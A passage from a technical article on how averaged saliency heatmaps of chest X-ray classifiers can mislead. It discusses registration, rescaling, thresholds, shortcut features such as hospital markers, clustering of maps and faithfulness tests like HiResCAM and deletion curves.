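For example, if one person's lungs reach from column 50 to column 450 of the image and another's from 100 to 400, the average box reaches from 75 to 425. A point one fifth of the way across the lungs is at column 130 in the first person and column 160 in the second. Registration moves both to column 145, which is one fifth of the way across the average box. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used a similar method to average records of where radiologists looked, with boxes for the lungs and heart.

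Matching the four corners of an upright box around the lungs can only shift and stretch an image horizontally and vertically. This corrects for a person's size and position, but not for an unusually wide heart or an aorta that curves further to one side. The neck and flanks lie outside the box, so they are aligned only indirectly, through the fit to the lungs. This limits the maps of Yang and colleagues, since some of their conclusions concern those areas.

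The average maps reported for people in their twenties had high values on the first ribs, the neck and lower thoracic spine, the rib cage and the manubrium (the upper part of the breastbone). These areas faded with age. From about age 40, the average maps were bright on the heart and the aortic arch, the bend in the body's main artery above the heart. The soft tissue of the chest wall and flanks contributed at all ages.

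Yang and colleagues match these patterns to what anatomists know about ageing. For example, the cartilage of the first rib turns to bone in the second and third decades of life, and the aortic arch widens after 40. They conclude that the agreement "proves the reliability of our model". The agreement makes the maps plausible, but they did not test faithfulness by covering the aortic arch and checking whether the estimated age changed.

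Their description also leaves out the rescaling, and the claim that the ribs faded depends on it. Suppose the ribs have a value of 2 in both younger and older people, while the aortic arch rises from 1 in younger people to 4 in older people. If each map is divided by its own peak value, the ribs fall from 1 to 0.5 even though their original value is the same. Readers therefore can't tell whether the ribs contributed less in older people or the aortic arch contributed more.

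A common scale for all groups would settle this. *Human-to-monkey transfer learning identifies the frontal white matter as a key determinant* (2023), a study of brain scans, used something similar. It averaged saliency maps separately for younger and older subjects and, to compare brain regions, scaled the mean values by the minimum and maximum of the whole sample.

The age maps involve no decision threshold, because the network estimates a quantity. Yang and colleagues could have used a threshold in mapping the network they trained to tell men from women. They name the breast shadow and the lower neck as its most relevant regions, but they print no map and do not describe how they selected the radiographs. They report a threshold of 0.85 for this network only in connection with its accuracy.

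### What other studies report

In *Chest radiography as a biomarker of ageing* (2023), Mitsuyama, Matsumoto and colleagues also averaged maps by age, in 20-year groups. Their 8,046 radiographs came from 3,467 healthy people at a Japanese hospital that had contributed no training data. They used SHAP instead of Grad-CAM. SHAP estimates how much each group of pixels raises or lowers the output, using a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Two radiologists then described the hot and cold regions of the averaged maps. According to its caption, a figure in AuntMinnie's *AI model estimates patient age on chest x-rays* shows the averaged radiographs above the averaged maps.

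The article's main text mentions no registration or rescaling. The researchers X-rayed everyone standing and from behind, which keeps the chests in roughly the same place, but a small person's lungs still appear smaller than a tall person's. They also included every examination of each participant, an average of 2.3 radiographs per person, so people who came for frequent check-ups count more than those who came once.

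Averages for disease networks can be harder to reconstruct. Ridwan (2025), in *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection*, divided Grad-CAM maps of children's radiographs into six lung zones and reported each zone's mean value for normal and pneumonia cases. The mean was higher for pneumonia in one of the middle zones (0.673, against 0.193 for normal cases) but lower in one of the upper zones (0.275, against 0.544). Ridwan does not state which radiographs went into these means, whether the network had classified them correctly, or how the zones corresponded to the anatomy. It is also unclear whether the maps of normal children show evidence for pneumonia or against it, so the upper-zone means have no clear interpretation.

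Haupt and colleagues avoided registration by averaging, instead of the maps, the share of each heatmap's total value that lay inside the patient's lungs, which a segmentation network had outlined. The mean share was 64.7% for men and 60.8% for women. It doesn't show where in the lungs the maps were bright, but differences in body size affect it much less than they affect an averaged map.

| Study | Radiographs | Cut-off on the output | Rescaling of each map | Registration | What the researchers averaged |
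|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Healthy adults, by five-year age group | None (age estimate) | Not stated | Lung box warped to an average box | Maps |
| Mitsuyama and colleagues | 8,046 of healthy adults, by 20-year age group | None (age estimate) | Not in the main text | Not in the main text | Maps |
| Ridwan | Normal and pneumonia cases, selection not stated | Not stated | "Normalized", no formula | Six zones, boundaries not stated | Values per zone |
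| Haupt and colleagues | 1,000 test radiographs, by sex and outcome | 0.462, to sort the outcomes | 0 to 1 | Each patient's own lung outline | Share inside the lungs |

Only one of the four studies gives a formula for rescaling, and only one describes how it warped the maps. None includes an average map of the radiographs whose predicted probability was above a cut-off. Zech and colleagues also averaged heatmaps for a network that identified which hospital system a radiograph came from.

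Most researchers print single maps rather than averages, even when they want to describe a group. In *Age prediction using a large chest X-ray dataset*, Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues (2019) showed examples from patients whose age their network had estimated to within nine years, as it did for 93% of the validation radiographs. From these few pictures they concluded that the bright regions varied more among people aged 25 to 65 than among those over 65. *Predicting pediatric age from chest X-rays using deep learning* (2025) uses sample images to represent boys and girls in five age groups, and describes a trend towards larger bright areas in older children. Either the colour scale or the choice of children could produce such a trend by itself.

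*Deep learning-based age estimation from chest X-rays indicates cardiovascular prognosis* (2022) likewise uses example maps to argue that its network relied mainly on the top of the mediastinum (the space between the lungs) and the bones around it. AuntMinnie's *CXR-Age algorithm assesses biological age on chest radiographs* describes a network whose age estimates help to predict mortality. The article illustrates the network with one 55-year-old man's map, which is bright on the aortic arch.

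Researchers also choose examples in different ways. *Reading Race* (2021), a study of networks that recognise a patient's recorded race, used random test radiographs from each group, both correctly and incorrectly classified, and five radiologists examined the maps. Bhave and colleagues visually inspected the maps of all their test radiographs for common patterns and printed five examples. The clinicians who reviewed 100 heatmaps for *PulmoX-Net* (2026) saw only maps of correctly classified radiographs, so their ratings don't apply to the network's mistakes.

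*Multimodal deep learning approach for frailty classification* (2026) describes a network that combines a chest radiograph with an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The paper shows two cases per class and states that no typical ECG pattern can be inferred from so few. Such caution is unusual, and it would also be appropriate for most sets of example radiographs.

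### Other averages and other thresholds

Many researchers use "averaged Grad-CAM" to mean the average of several maps of one radiograph, so a caption such as "averaged Grad-CAM, threshold 0.5" may not refer to an average over patients. Maps of one radiograph need no registration because they all come from the same image.

The maps may come from several networks. Haupt and colleagues trained theirs five times with different random seeds, which set the starting values of some weights and the order of the training images. For each radiograph, they rescaled the five maps and took the mean. *Deep learning in veterinary medicine*, a study of chest radiographs of cats, combines 200 predictions for one image into an "averaged Grad-CAM". Ridwan ran a single network 20 times with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network on each run, and averaged the results. These averages make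 the map less dependent on chance, but they don't show whether the next patient's map would look similar.

Other researchers average over classes. The network of Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues had 14 outputs, and they wanted a single map per radiograph to compare with radiologists' gaze. They used a weighted mean:

H̄ = Σ_c ψ_c H_c / Σ_c ψ_c

Here H_c is the Grad-CAM map for class c and ψ_c is its weight. They tried three sets of weights on 91 radiographs. The first used a threshold, giving a weight of 1 to classes with a score above 0 (a probability above 0.5) and 0 to the others. The second used the probabilities as weights, and the third weighted all classes equally. For their network without attention layers, the correlation between the averaged maps and the radiologists' gaze was 0.25 with the threshold, 0.41 with probabilities and 0.44 with equal weights.

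Equal weights probably did best because radiologists also look in places where they find nothing. An outline of the lungs and the space between them, made without a network, scored 0.64. A wide map over the chest scores well on this measure regardless of what the classifier uses, so the result is no reason to prefer equal weights when explaining a prediction.

In *A radiographic, deep transfer learning framework, adapted to estimate lung opacities*, Vardhan, Makhnevich and colleagues (2023) also weighted classes by probability. Their classes were four grades of lung opacity, from clear to severe. If a network gives "mild" and "severe" a probability of 0.5 each, the combined map weights the evidence for both grades equally, and a reader can't tell which grade a bright cell supports. The researchers then averaged the maps of two networks, one trained to grade the left lung and the other the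 right.

An average can also combine maps from different layers of one network. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) compares Grad-CAM maps of the last layer with averages over all layers, in networks that identify which of four public collections a radiograph comes from. The two were similar for cropped radiographs and for images reduced to the lungs and heart. When the input was only a drawing of the organs' shapes or outlines, the average covered more of the anatomy and looked less random. Since layers differ in grid size and gradient scale, the average again depends on how the maps are rescaled.

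The word "threshold" is just as ambiguous. A cut-off on the probability can select radiographs for an average or, as with Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues, select classes within one radiograph. A cut-off on the heatmap itself selects pixels. *Reading Race* used a cut-off of 0.1 on the blue channel of the coloured heatmap to mark a region, covered that region with the smallest rectangle that contained it, and tested the network on the covered images. Haupt and colleagues clipped each map at its 80th percentile before calculating the share inside the lungs. Neither cut-off determined which patients the researchers included.

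If researchers apply a cut-off to each heatmap before averaging, the result shows how often each cell was bright. For example, with a cut-off of 0.5, the two-cell maps [1, 0.4], [1, 0.4] and [0, 1] become [1, 0], [1, 0] and [0, 1], which average to [0.67, 0.33]. If researchers average the original maps first, they get [0.67, 0.6]. Both cells are then above the cut-off, although the second was below it in two of the three radiographs.

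## What an averaged heatmap can and cannot say

A bright cell in an averaged heatmap can come from a few radiographs or from all of them, and a feature that half the predictions depend on can be almost invisible. Yang and colleagues infer that their network uses the aortic arch because the arch is bright on their averaged maps, but those maps don't show how many radiographs contributed to that brightness.

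### A network that recognises the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 to identify which of three US hospital systems a radiograph came from. It correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 test radiographs from the NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 737 of 771 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. Recognizing the hospital system could also improve a pneumonia classifier's predictions, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. On the pooled test images from these two systems, ranking patients by hospital system alone gives an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

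To find out which parts of the image gave the hospital away, the researchers treated every cell of the 7×7 grid as a small classifier. For hospital system h, a cell's score is

Y_h(i,j) = b_h + M_h(i,j)

where M_h is the CAM for that hospital system and b_h is its bias. A softmax then turns the cell's three scores into probabilities:

P(i,j) = exp Y_NIH(i,j) / Σ_h exp Y_h(i,j)

The head averages the 49 cells, so P(i,j) is the probability of "NIH" that the network would give if every cell held the same values as cell (i,j).

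Zech and colleagues averaged these probabilities over 100 NIH radiographs. On average, 35.7 of a radiograph's 49 cells gave a probability of at least 95% that the image came from the NIH. The number ranged from 21 to all 49. In the averaged map, the probabilities were especially high in the corners.

The caption "The network uses the corners" would be misleading, because in a radiograph where every cell gives the right answer by itself, the network would probably still recognise the hospital if someone painted over the corners. The corners could also be bright because of an object, a printed letter, the edge of the X-ray beam or the way the hospital's software compresses images, and the heatmap doesn't show which.

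One of the causes, a small metal token, was revealed only by maps of individual radiographs. Technicians place the token in the corner of the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Zech and colleagues also had to change the calculation to make the token stand out. They subtracted the other two hospitals' scores from the NIH score in each cell, then subtracted the mean over all the cells. Without this change, the token was hard to distinguish from the many other cells that also favoured the NIH. Averaging probabilities makes such differences even harder to see, because a probability cannot exceed 1. In a choice between two hospitals, a lead of 3 in the score gives a probability of 0.953 and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995, so the two cells look almost the same although one has far more evidence.

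A reader who saw only the individual maps would have been misled in the opposite direction. They would conclude that the network reads the token, and might expect that cropping it out would solve the problem. The average shows that evidence for the hospital is nearly everywhere in the image. Zech and colleagues suggest that this evidence comes from subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images. Some of it could still come from the token, which can affect cells well beyond its own. Zech and colleagues could have separated these explanations by covering the tokens and running the network again, but they did not.

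A heatmap can't point to a feature that affects every pixel, such as an inverted colour scale. Another of their networks distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients without error in 6,254 portable radiographs. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours, so air appeared white. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

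### Two examples with 100 flags

Invented data make it easier to see how an average can go wrong, because we know the right answer. Suppose a network flags 100 radiographs, using only one cell of the 7×7 grid for each. Each heatmap is 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere, so it shows exactly what the network used.

In example A, the network bases 90 of its flags on lesions spread evenly over 30 lung cells and the other 10 on a marker that is always in the same corner. In example B, it bases 50 flags on the heart, which is always in the same cell, and 50 on a marker whose position is spread evenly over 25 cells.

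| | Flags | Cells | Average in each cell | Average after rescaling to a peak of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lesions | 90 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| A: corner marker | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| B: heart | 50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| B: moving marker | 50 | 25 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

In example A, nine out of ten flags are based on real disease, but the map is brightest in the corner, so a reader would think the network is broken. The map in example B shows a bright heart on an almost uniform blue background. A reader would think this network is sound, even though half its flags are based on a marker.

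The brightness of a feature in an averaged heatmap depends on how often the network uses it and how much its position varies between radiographs. The heart's position varies little compared with that of lung lesions, chest tubes, electrodes and the markers technicians place by hand. Averages therefore tend to show the heart and spine more brightly than most of the features that would interest a doctor or someone checking whether the network relies on shortcuts.

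Real maps also vary in strength. A cell's average is f × m, where f is the share of radiographs in which the cell is above zero and m is its mean value in those radiographs. An average of 0.10 can come from a value of 1 in a tenth of the radiographs or 0.1 in all of them. The averaged heatmap looks the same in both cases, although "the network uses this region" suggests the second.

Registration makes this worse for anything that isn't part of the body, because aligning the lungs can move a shortcut, such as a printed letter, from the same place in every image to different places. In the earlier example, one person's lungs reach from column 50 to column 450 and the other's from column 100 to column 400. Registration rescales both to the average box, from column 75 to column 425. A letter printed at column 20 of both images then ends up at column 49 in the first and outside the frame in the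 second.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found the same effect in real photographs of ships. The network recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow, but the average of the individual heatmaps was brightest in the centre of the image, where photographers put ships.

Adding up the cells of a region gives a total that doesn't depend on where in the region the evidence falls. In example A, the total is 0.90 for the lungs and 0.10 for the corner, which matches the flags. But the total also grows with the region's size. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, had this problem with a network that detects Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. Their totals mostly reflected how large each brain area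 was, so they also divided each total by the area's volume. In example A, dividing by size would again give 0.03 for the lungs and 0.10 for the corner. A paper can report both the total, which measures how much of the evidence lies in a region, and this density, which shows where the evidence is most concentrated. Both require someone to have drawn the region beforehand, and an anatomical atlas has no region for a marker that could be anywhere.

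### What a threshold selects

The 100 flags of the examples came from nowhere in particular. In a real study, a threshold chooses them, and it chooses by the network's output instead of by the patient's condition. An average over all flags mixes true and false positives:

H̄ = q H̄_TP + (1 − q) H̄_FP

Here q is the share of flags that are correct, and H̄_TP and H̄_FP are the averaged heatmaps of the true and false positives. This share depends heavily on how common the disease is. In Haupt and colleagues' test set, half of the patients had pneumonia, and 76% of the flags were correct. If the same network kept its sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where 10% of patients had pneumonia, 1,000 patients would produce 81 true positives and about 230 false ones. About three quarters of the averaged "pneumonia" heatmap would then come from patients without pneumonia. This is plausible, since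 47% to 66% of the flags were false in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*.

A high threshold doesn't guarantee that the maps show disease. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert and tested it on MIMIC-CXR, from another hospital. They looked at the Grad-CAM maps of every radiograph that the network gave a pneumothorax probability of at least 0.9. The map was bright in the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 true positives and in all 8 false positives.

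An average of these 26 maps would have a bright patch where a pneumothorax could plausibly be, which would suggest that the network detects collapsed lungs. Zhang and colleagues instead suspect that the network learned to expect the disease in this place. Doctors sometimes cause a pneumothorax when they insert a catheter on the right side, and such cases may be overrepresented in CheXpert. Zhang and colleagues call their evidence qualitative, and the number of cases is small. Software extracted the labels from written reports, so a few of the 8 patients may have had a pneumothorax. Still, separating the errors raised a doubt that the joint average would have hidden.

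The threshold also leaves out the patients the network missed, who are often the more interesting cases. If a network depends on the chest tube to detect a pneumothorax, an average of its flagged patients will include hardly any who have a pneumothorax but no tube. Maps of missed patients can still contain evidence for the finding. The DenseNet-121 in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* often produced evidence that was concentrated on the chest but too weak to cross the threshold. This evidence was more concentrated than in patients the network had correctly left unflagged.

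A standard Grad-CAM map of a network's single pneumothorax output leaves out negative evidence, so the bright areas on the map of a missed case can't be evidence against the disease. Zhang and colleagues, whose network has a single pneumothorax output, found that the maps of confidently missed pneumothoraces (with a probability of at most 0.1) were bright at the edges of the image, and took this as spurious evidence for "no pneumothorax". The bright edges may instead be weak evidence for the disease that the rescaling made look strong.

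The same threshold can select very different groups at different hospitals. With thresholds tuned on NIH images, the DenseNet-121 in the three-hospital study flagged 42.4% of the patients with oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH. At Stanford it flagged only 0.8%, or one patient out of 121, although it still ranked patients reasonably well. An "average oedema heatmap" of the patients flagged at Stanford would therefore include only one true positive. Differences between that map and the NIH average would reflect the threshold more than the network or the patients.

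### The algebra of the average

For a pooling head, the total of an unrescaled, unwarped mean CAM is Z(s̄ − b), and this also shows exactly what a threshold does to the average. A probability of at least t is the same as a score of at least ln(t / (1 − t)), so the mean score s̄ of the selected radiographs is at least that high. For every threshold, therefore,

Σᵢⱼ M̄(i,j) ≥ Z (ln(t / (1 − t)) − b)

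With 49 cells and a bias of 0, the total is at least 0 for a threshold of 0.5, at least 107.7 for 0.9 and at least 225.2 for 0.99. Raising the threshold can't lower the total, because it removes the radiographs with the lowest scores, and the mean score of the others stays the same or goes up.

This is true of any pooling head, including one with random weights. If a paper reports that the averaged map gets brighter as the network becomes more confident, that result follows from the definition of the map and is not evidence about the quality of the network. Only a change in how the evidence is distributed over the cells is a finding.

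Finished Grad-CAM maps don't obey the rule. Suppose radiograph 1 has the two-cell CAM [10, −8] and radiograph 2 has [3, 1], again with a bias of 0. The scores are 1 and 2, and the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.88. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 removes radiograph 1:

| Threshold | Radiographs | Mean total with negatives | Mean total without negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 7 |
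| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The total rises in one column and falls in the other. Radiograph 1 had strong evidence both for and against the finding, but a reader who sees only the Grad-CAM version might conclude that confident flags are based on less evidence.

The second result concerns the contents of the average. Because the head's weights are the same for every radiograph, the sum over radiographs can come before the sum over channels:

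M̄(i,j) = (1/|S|) Σₙ Σₖ wₖ Aₖₙ(i,j) = Σₖ wₖ Āₖ(i,j)

Aₖₙ is feature map k of radiograph n, and Āₖ is the mean of this feature map over the selected radiographs. The averaged CAM is therefore a sum of the mean feature maps, weighted by the head's weights. It contains no information about individual radiographs beyond these means.

Dividing a cell's average value by Z gives exactly that cell's mean contribution to the score. An averaged CAM can therefore support a statement such as "Across these flags, the cells over the heart added 0.8 to the score on average."

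An averaged heatmap can't show how the network combined the evidence in each patient. Suppose there is one channel, with a weight of 1, and two groups of patients. In group 1, half the patients have a value of 4 in the heart cell and 0 in the marker cell, and the other half have the reverse. In group 2, every patient has a value of 2 in both cells. The mean feature map has a 2 in both cells for both groups, so their averaged CAMs are identical. If the network flags a patient when the two values total at least 3, it flags everyone in both groups. Painting over the marker sets the marker cell to 0, which removes half of the flags in group 1 and all of them in group 2.

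The mean feature maps also differ from those the network would compute from the mean radiograph, because the layers before the head are not linear. The network might not flag the mean radiograph at all. Papers that lay the averaged heatmap over the averaged radiograph, as Yang and colleagues do, pair the heatmap with an image the network never processed.

### The case for averaging

Averaging still makes sense because single heatmaps are noisy. If every map were the same pattern plus independent random errors, averaging N maps would reduce the error by a factor of √N, so an average of 100 maps would be ten times as precise as one map.

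This argument applies when the differences between the maps are errors, because averaging removes them and keeps the pattern. But if the network flags one patient because of the heart and another because of a marker, averaging also removes that difference, which is the most important information in the data.

Averaging suits brain scans in Alzheimer's disease better than chest radiographs in pneumonia, because researchers can register the scans to a standard brain and the disease tends to damage the same structures, while pneumonia has no standard location. *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns* (2022) averaged the heatmaps of 502 scans and compared the result with a map from a meta-analysis of earlier imaging studies. It measured agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their sizes. The best of three heatmap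 methods reached 0.550, compared with 0.479 for the weights of a simpler linear classifier. These are the best values after trying different amounts of smoothing, and they measure only localisation, but they show that an average can recover a pattern that other researchers found by other means.

Averaging also protects against selective reporting, because it uses every map. Anyone with thousands of maps can find five that look convincing, and a reader can't tell that they were selected. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that heatmaps of individual predictions can't establish that a network consistently avoids shortcuts. The visual inspection by Bhave and colleagues also covers every map. Inspection takes longer than averaging, but a person who looks at the maps one by one can notice a marker whose position varies between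 images.

### Better averages

Researchers can remedy most of the problems by using the heatmaps they already have. The simplest remedy is to report errors separately. Böhle and colleagues printed one average map for each of the four outcomes: true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. All four maps show evidence for Alzheimer's disease, so readers can compare them on one scale. A chest X-ray study could do the same with the pneumonia score. If the averages of true and false positives look alike, as the maps of Zhang and colleagues did, the bright area is not evidence that a positive prediction is correct.

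Comparing the average heatmap of flagged radiographs with that of unflagged ones shows which parts are specific to the flagged ones. *Explainable concept mappings of MRI* (2024) found that the mean maps of Alzheimer's patients and healthy people looked very similar, so it printed their difference. Böhle and colleagues divided the evidence in each brain area by its value in the average healthy person, because healthy brains also have some features the network associates with the disease. For a pooling head, the difference between the mean CAMs of flagged and unflagged radiographs sums to Z times the difference between their mean scores, because the bias cancels out. If the corner in example A also averaged 0.10 in the unflagged radiographs, it would disappear from the difference map and the lungs would remain.

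The choice of comparison group limits what a difference map can show. Flagged patients are often sicker, and technicians more often X-ray them in bed with a portable machine, so the map can highlight anything that goes with being very ill. Among patients with the same disease, comparing those the network flagged with those it missed removes part of this problem.

Similar average heatmaps don't show that a network treats two groups alike. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection* compares average heatmaps for women and men on a common colour scale and reports no clear difference, even though the network worked better for women. The paper also includes individual people's heatmaps to give an impression of how much they vary.

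A map of the spread does this for the whole group. *Ensembles of Convolutional Neural Networks models for pediatric pneumonia diagnosis* (2020) prints the standard deviation of each pixel next to the mean. There, the spread is between several networks' maps of the same child's radiograph, but the calculation works equally well across patients. For cells that are either 0 or 1, a mean of f gives a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)). The corner in example A has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.30, whereas a corner with a value of 0.10 in every radiograph would have a standard deviation of 0. In example B, the heart has a standard deviation of 0.50, which shows that many flags have no evidence there. The spread doesn't show where the evidence for those flags is, because the marker cells have a standard deviation of only 0.14.

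An even simpler check is to count how many individual maps peak in the brightest area of the average. The count is 10 out of 100 in example A and 50 out of 100 in example B. Printing this count in the caption would prevent the wrong conclusion in either example.

Researchers can also group similar maps before averaging them. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to do this. SpRAy shrinks all the heatmaps to a common size and links them in a network, with stronger links between more similar maps. It then divides the network into clusters with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The eigenvalues, a set of numbers calculated from the links, help show how many clusters there are. A large gap between two successive eigenvalues indicates as many well-separated clusters as there are eigenvalues before the gap. A person can then look at a few clusters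 instead of thousands of maps.

They applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier that recognised horses in photographs. It found four clusters of heatmaps. The maps in one cluster were bright on the horse and rider, those in another on hurdles and other riding equipment, and those in the remaining two on a line of text naming the source of the photograph, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. To confirm that the text was a shortcut, the researchers removed it, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the text onto a picture of a car, the classifier classified the car as a horse. SpRAy also showed that a separate neural network used the padding at the image borders as a shortcut for recognising aeroplanes, which the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps by eye.

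*Cluster Activation Mapping with Applications to Medical Imaging* (2020) uses a network to sort CT scans into clusters without labels, then averages the maps in each cluster to highlight the regions those scans share.

SpRAy groups heatmaps by where they are bright, regardless of what object is there, so it can separate maps that highlight the same object. In the horse pictures, the source text formed two clusters, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, because it was in a different place in each. SpRAy would work well in example A, where the ten corner maps are identical and form the largest group. In example B, the 50 heart maps would form one cluster, but the marker maps would fall into 25 pairs, and two maps from different pairs have no more in common than a marker map and a heart map.

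Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* by using the feature maps instead of the heatmaps. They take the highest value of each feature map, so an object produces similar values wherever it appears in the image. They then compare a few radiographs that contain a known artefact, such as a pacemaker, with others that don't, and calculate the combination of these values that represents the artefact. The software ranks all the other images by how strongly they show this combination, a person checks the top of the list, and the corrected labels improve the next round. The first examples have to come from clustering or inspection. Pahde and colleagues also point out that some artefacts, such as slight shifts in brightness between scanners, can't be localised.

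Finally, researchers can repeat the average at several thresholds. Suppose that in example B the heart flags have probabilities between 0.5 and 0.9 and the marker flags have probabilities above 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, the heart is at 0.50 and each marker cell at 0.02. At 0.9, the heart drops to 0 and each marker cell rises to 0.04, so after rescaling the picture changes from a bright heart to 25 equally bright cells. Separate bands, such as 0.5 to 0.7, 0.7 to 0.9 and above 0.9, show this change more clearly than rising thresholds, because every average above 0.5 also includes the flags above 0.9. For CAMs with a positive total, dividing each average by its total removes the increase that follows from the algebra and leaves only the shift between regions. The number of radiographs in each band belongs in the caption, since the most confident band may hold very few, such as the 26 in Zhang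 and colleagues' study.

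## Whether a heatmap reflects the network's calculation

Counting peaks, clustering maps and separating errors are useful only if the individual heatmaps are faithful to the network's calculation. For some networks, researchers can check this with algebra for the cells of the last feature maps. To check it for the pixels of the radiograph, they have to remove parts of the image and record how the probability changes.

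### A cell that the score ignores

Suppose a network has one feature map with two cells, whose values (activations) are 1 and 3. The gradient of the score is 1 in the left cell and 0 in the right cell, so the score doesn't respond to the right cell at all. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients and multiplies the whole feature map by the result, 0.5. Multiplying each cell by its own gradient gives a very different map:

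| | Left cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Cell-by-cell product | 1 | 0 |

The Grad-CAM map is brightest in the cell that does not affect the score. If the activation in that cell rose from 3 to 30, the Grad-CAM value would rise from 1.5 to 15, but the score would stay the same.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, described this fault and proposed the cell-by-cell product as the remedy. HiResCAM adds up these products over all channels:

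G(i,j) = Σₖ gₖ(i,j) Aₖ(i,j)

The fault appears when the head has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map. Such a head is a single fully connected layer without any pooling:

s = b + Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i,j) Aₖ(i,j)

Each cell's gradient is then its weight wₖ(i,j), so the HiResCAM values add up to s − b, and each value is its cell's contribution to the score. In the example, with a bias of 0, the score is 1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 1, and all of it comes from the left cell. A head like this could learn to count a dark, featureless area as evidence of a pneumothorax at the top of the chest but not below the diaphragm, where it is usually gas in the stomach, while Grad-CAM could highlight such areas in both places.

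In a network with a pooling head, the gradients are the same in every cell, so averaging them changes nothing. Draelos and Carin prove that, with such a head, HiResCAM, CAM and Grad-CAM give the same map after rescaling if all three use the last feature maps. The usual heatmap of a DenseNet-121, which has such a head, therefore isn't distorted by the averaging.

With more than one fully connected layer, as in the older VGG-16 design, neither method is guaranteed to reflect the network's calculation. One reason is that a gradient measures only the effect of a slight change. For example, if two cells have activations A₁ = A₂ = 1, the score s = 1 − max(0, 1 − A₁ − A₂) is 1, and setting both activations to 0 would lower it to 0. But a slight change in either activation has no effect on the score, so both gradients are 0 and both methods produce a blank map.

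To measure the fault in practice, Draelos and Carin had to replace the pooling heads of a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-34 with fully connected ones. On everyday photographs, the Grad-CAM maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 kinds of object. They also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps without saying which method made each map. For most kinds of object, the workers more often picked the Grad-CAM map as bigger, smoother and better focused on the object. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with the object's outline, with a mean IoU on the ResNet of 31.8% against 29.1% for the other method. Because the less faithful method did better at localisation, Draelos and Carin reject IoU as a test of whether an explanation is correct.

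They also show two examples from chest CT scans. For two lung findings, the Grad-CAM maps were bright on the heart and the body wall, while the HiResCAM maps of the same network were bright in the lungs. Anyone who saw only the Grad-CAM maps would have suspected, perhaps wrongly, that the network was using a shortcut.

### From cells to pixels

Even an exact map of the cells is not an exact map of the radiograph, because each cell draws on a wide area of the image. To make this difference measurable, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, took a variant of VGG-16 with a 14×14 grid and permanently set to 0 every weight that connects the bottom nine rows of cells to the head. As a result, the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, can't influence the output. The network still recognised photographs well, with the right class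 among its five highest-scoring classes 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for a version without this restriction.

The researchers then made 200 test images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same species in the invisible strip. They scored each heatmap by dividing the magnitude of the strip (the square root of the sum of its squared heatmap values) by that of the whole map. A uniform map would score 0.49 and a faithful one 0. Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on one half of the images and 0.22 on the other, even though it passes the weight randomisation test, which checks whether a map changes when random weights replace the learned ones.

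HiResCAM scored 0, but its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, even though only the bottom 24% has no effect on the network's output. The pixels in between affect the output through cells higher up. The lowest working row of cells lies over pixel rows 65 to 80 but responds to pixels as far down as row 170.

In a chest X-ray network with a pooling head, a CAM likewise gives the exact contribution of the cell over the top of the right lung, but part of that contribution could come from a chest tube several centimetres away.

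### Deletion and insertion curves

Experiments on the image itself avoid this problem. The usual ones are the deletion and insertion tests that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in *RISE* (2018). A deletion test has five steps:

1. Divide the image into pixels or small patches and rank them by their heatmap values.
2. Replace the highest-ranked patch with a filler, such as black.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record the probability of the finding.
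4. Repeat with the next patch until none of the original image remains.
5. Plot the probability against the share of the image removed, and measure the area under the curve.

If the heatmap is faithful, the probability falls early and the area is small. An insertion test instead starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a faithful map gives a large area.

The earlier invented case, in which the probability is 0.90 with the chest tube and 0.20 without it, illustrates which heatmaps score well on the tests. If we divide the image into four patches, one contains the tube, one contains the air pocket and two contain neither. One heatmap ranks the tube patch first. Another ranks the air pocket patch first and the tube patch second.

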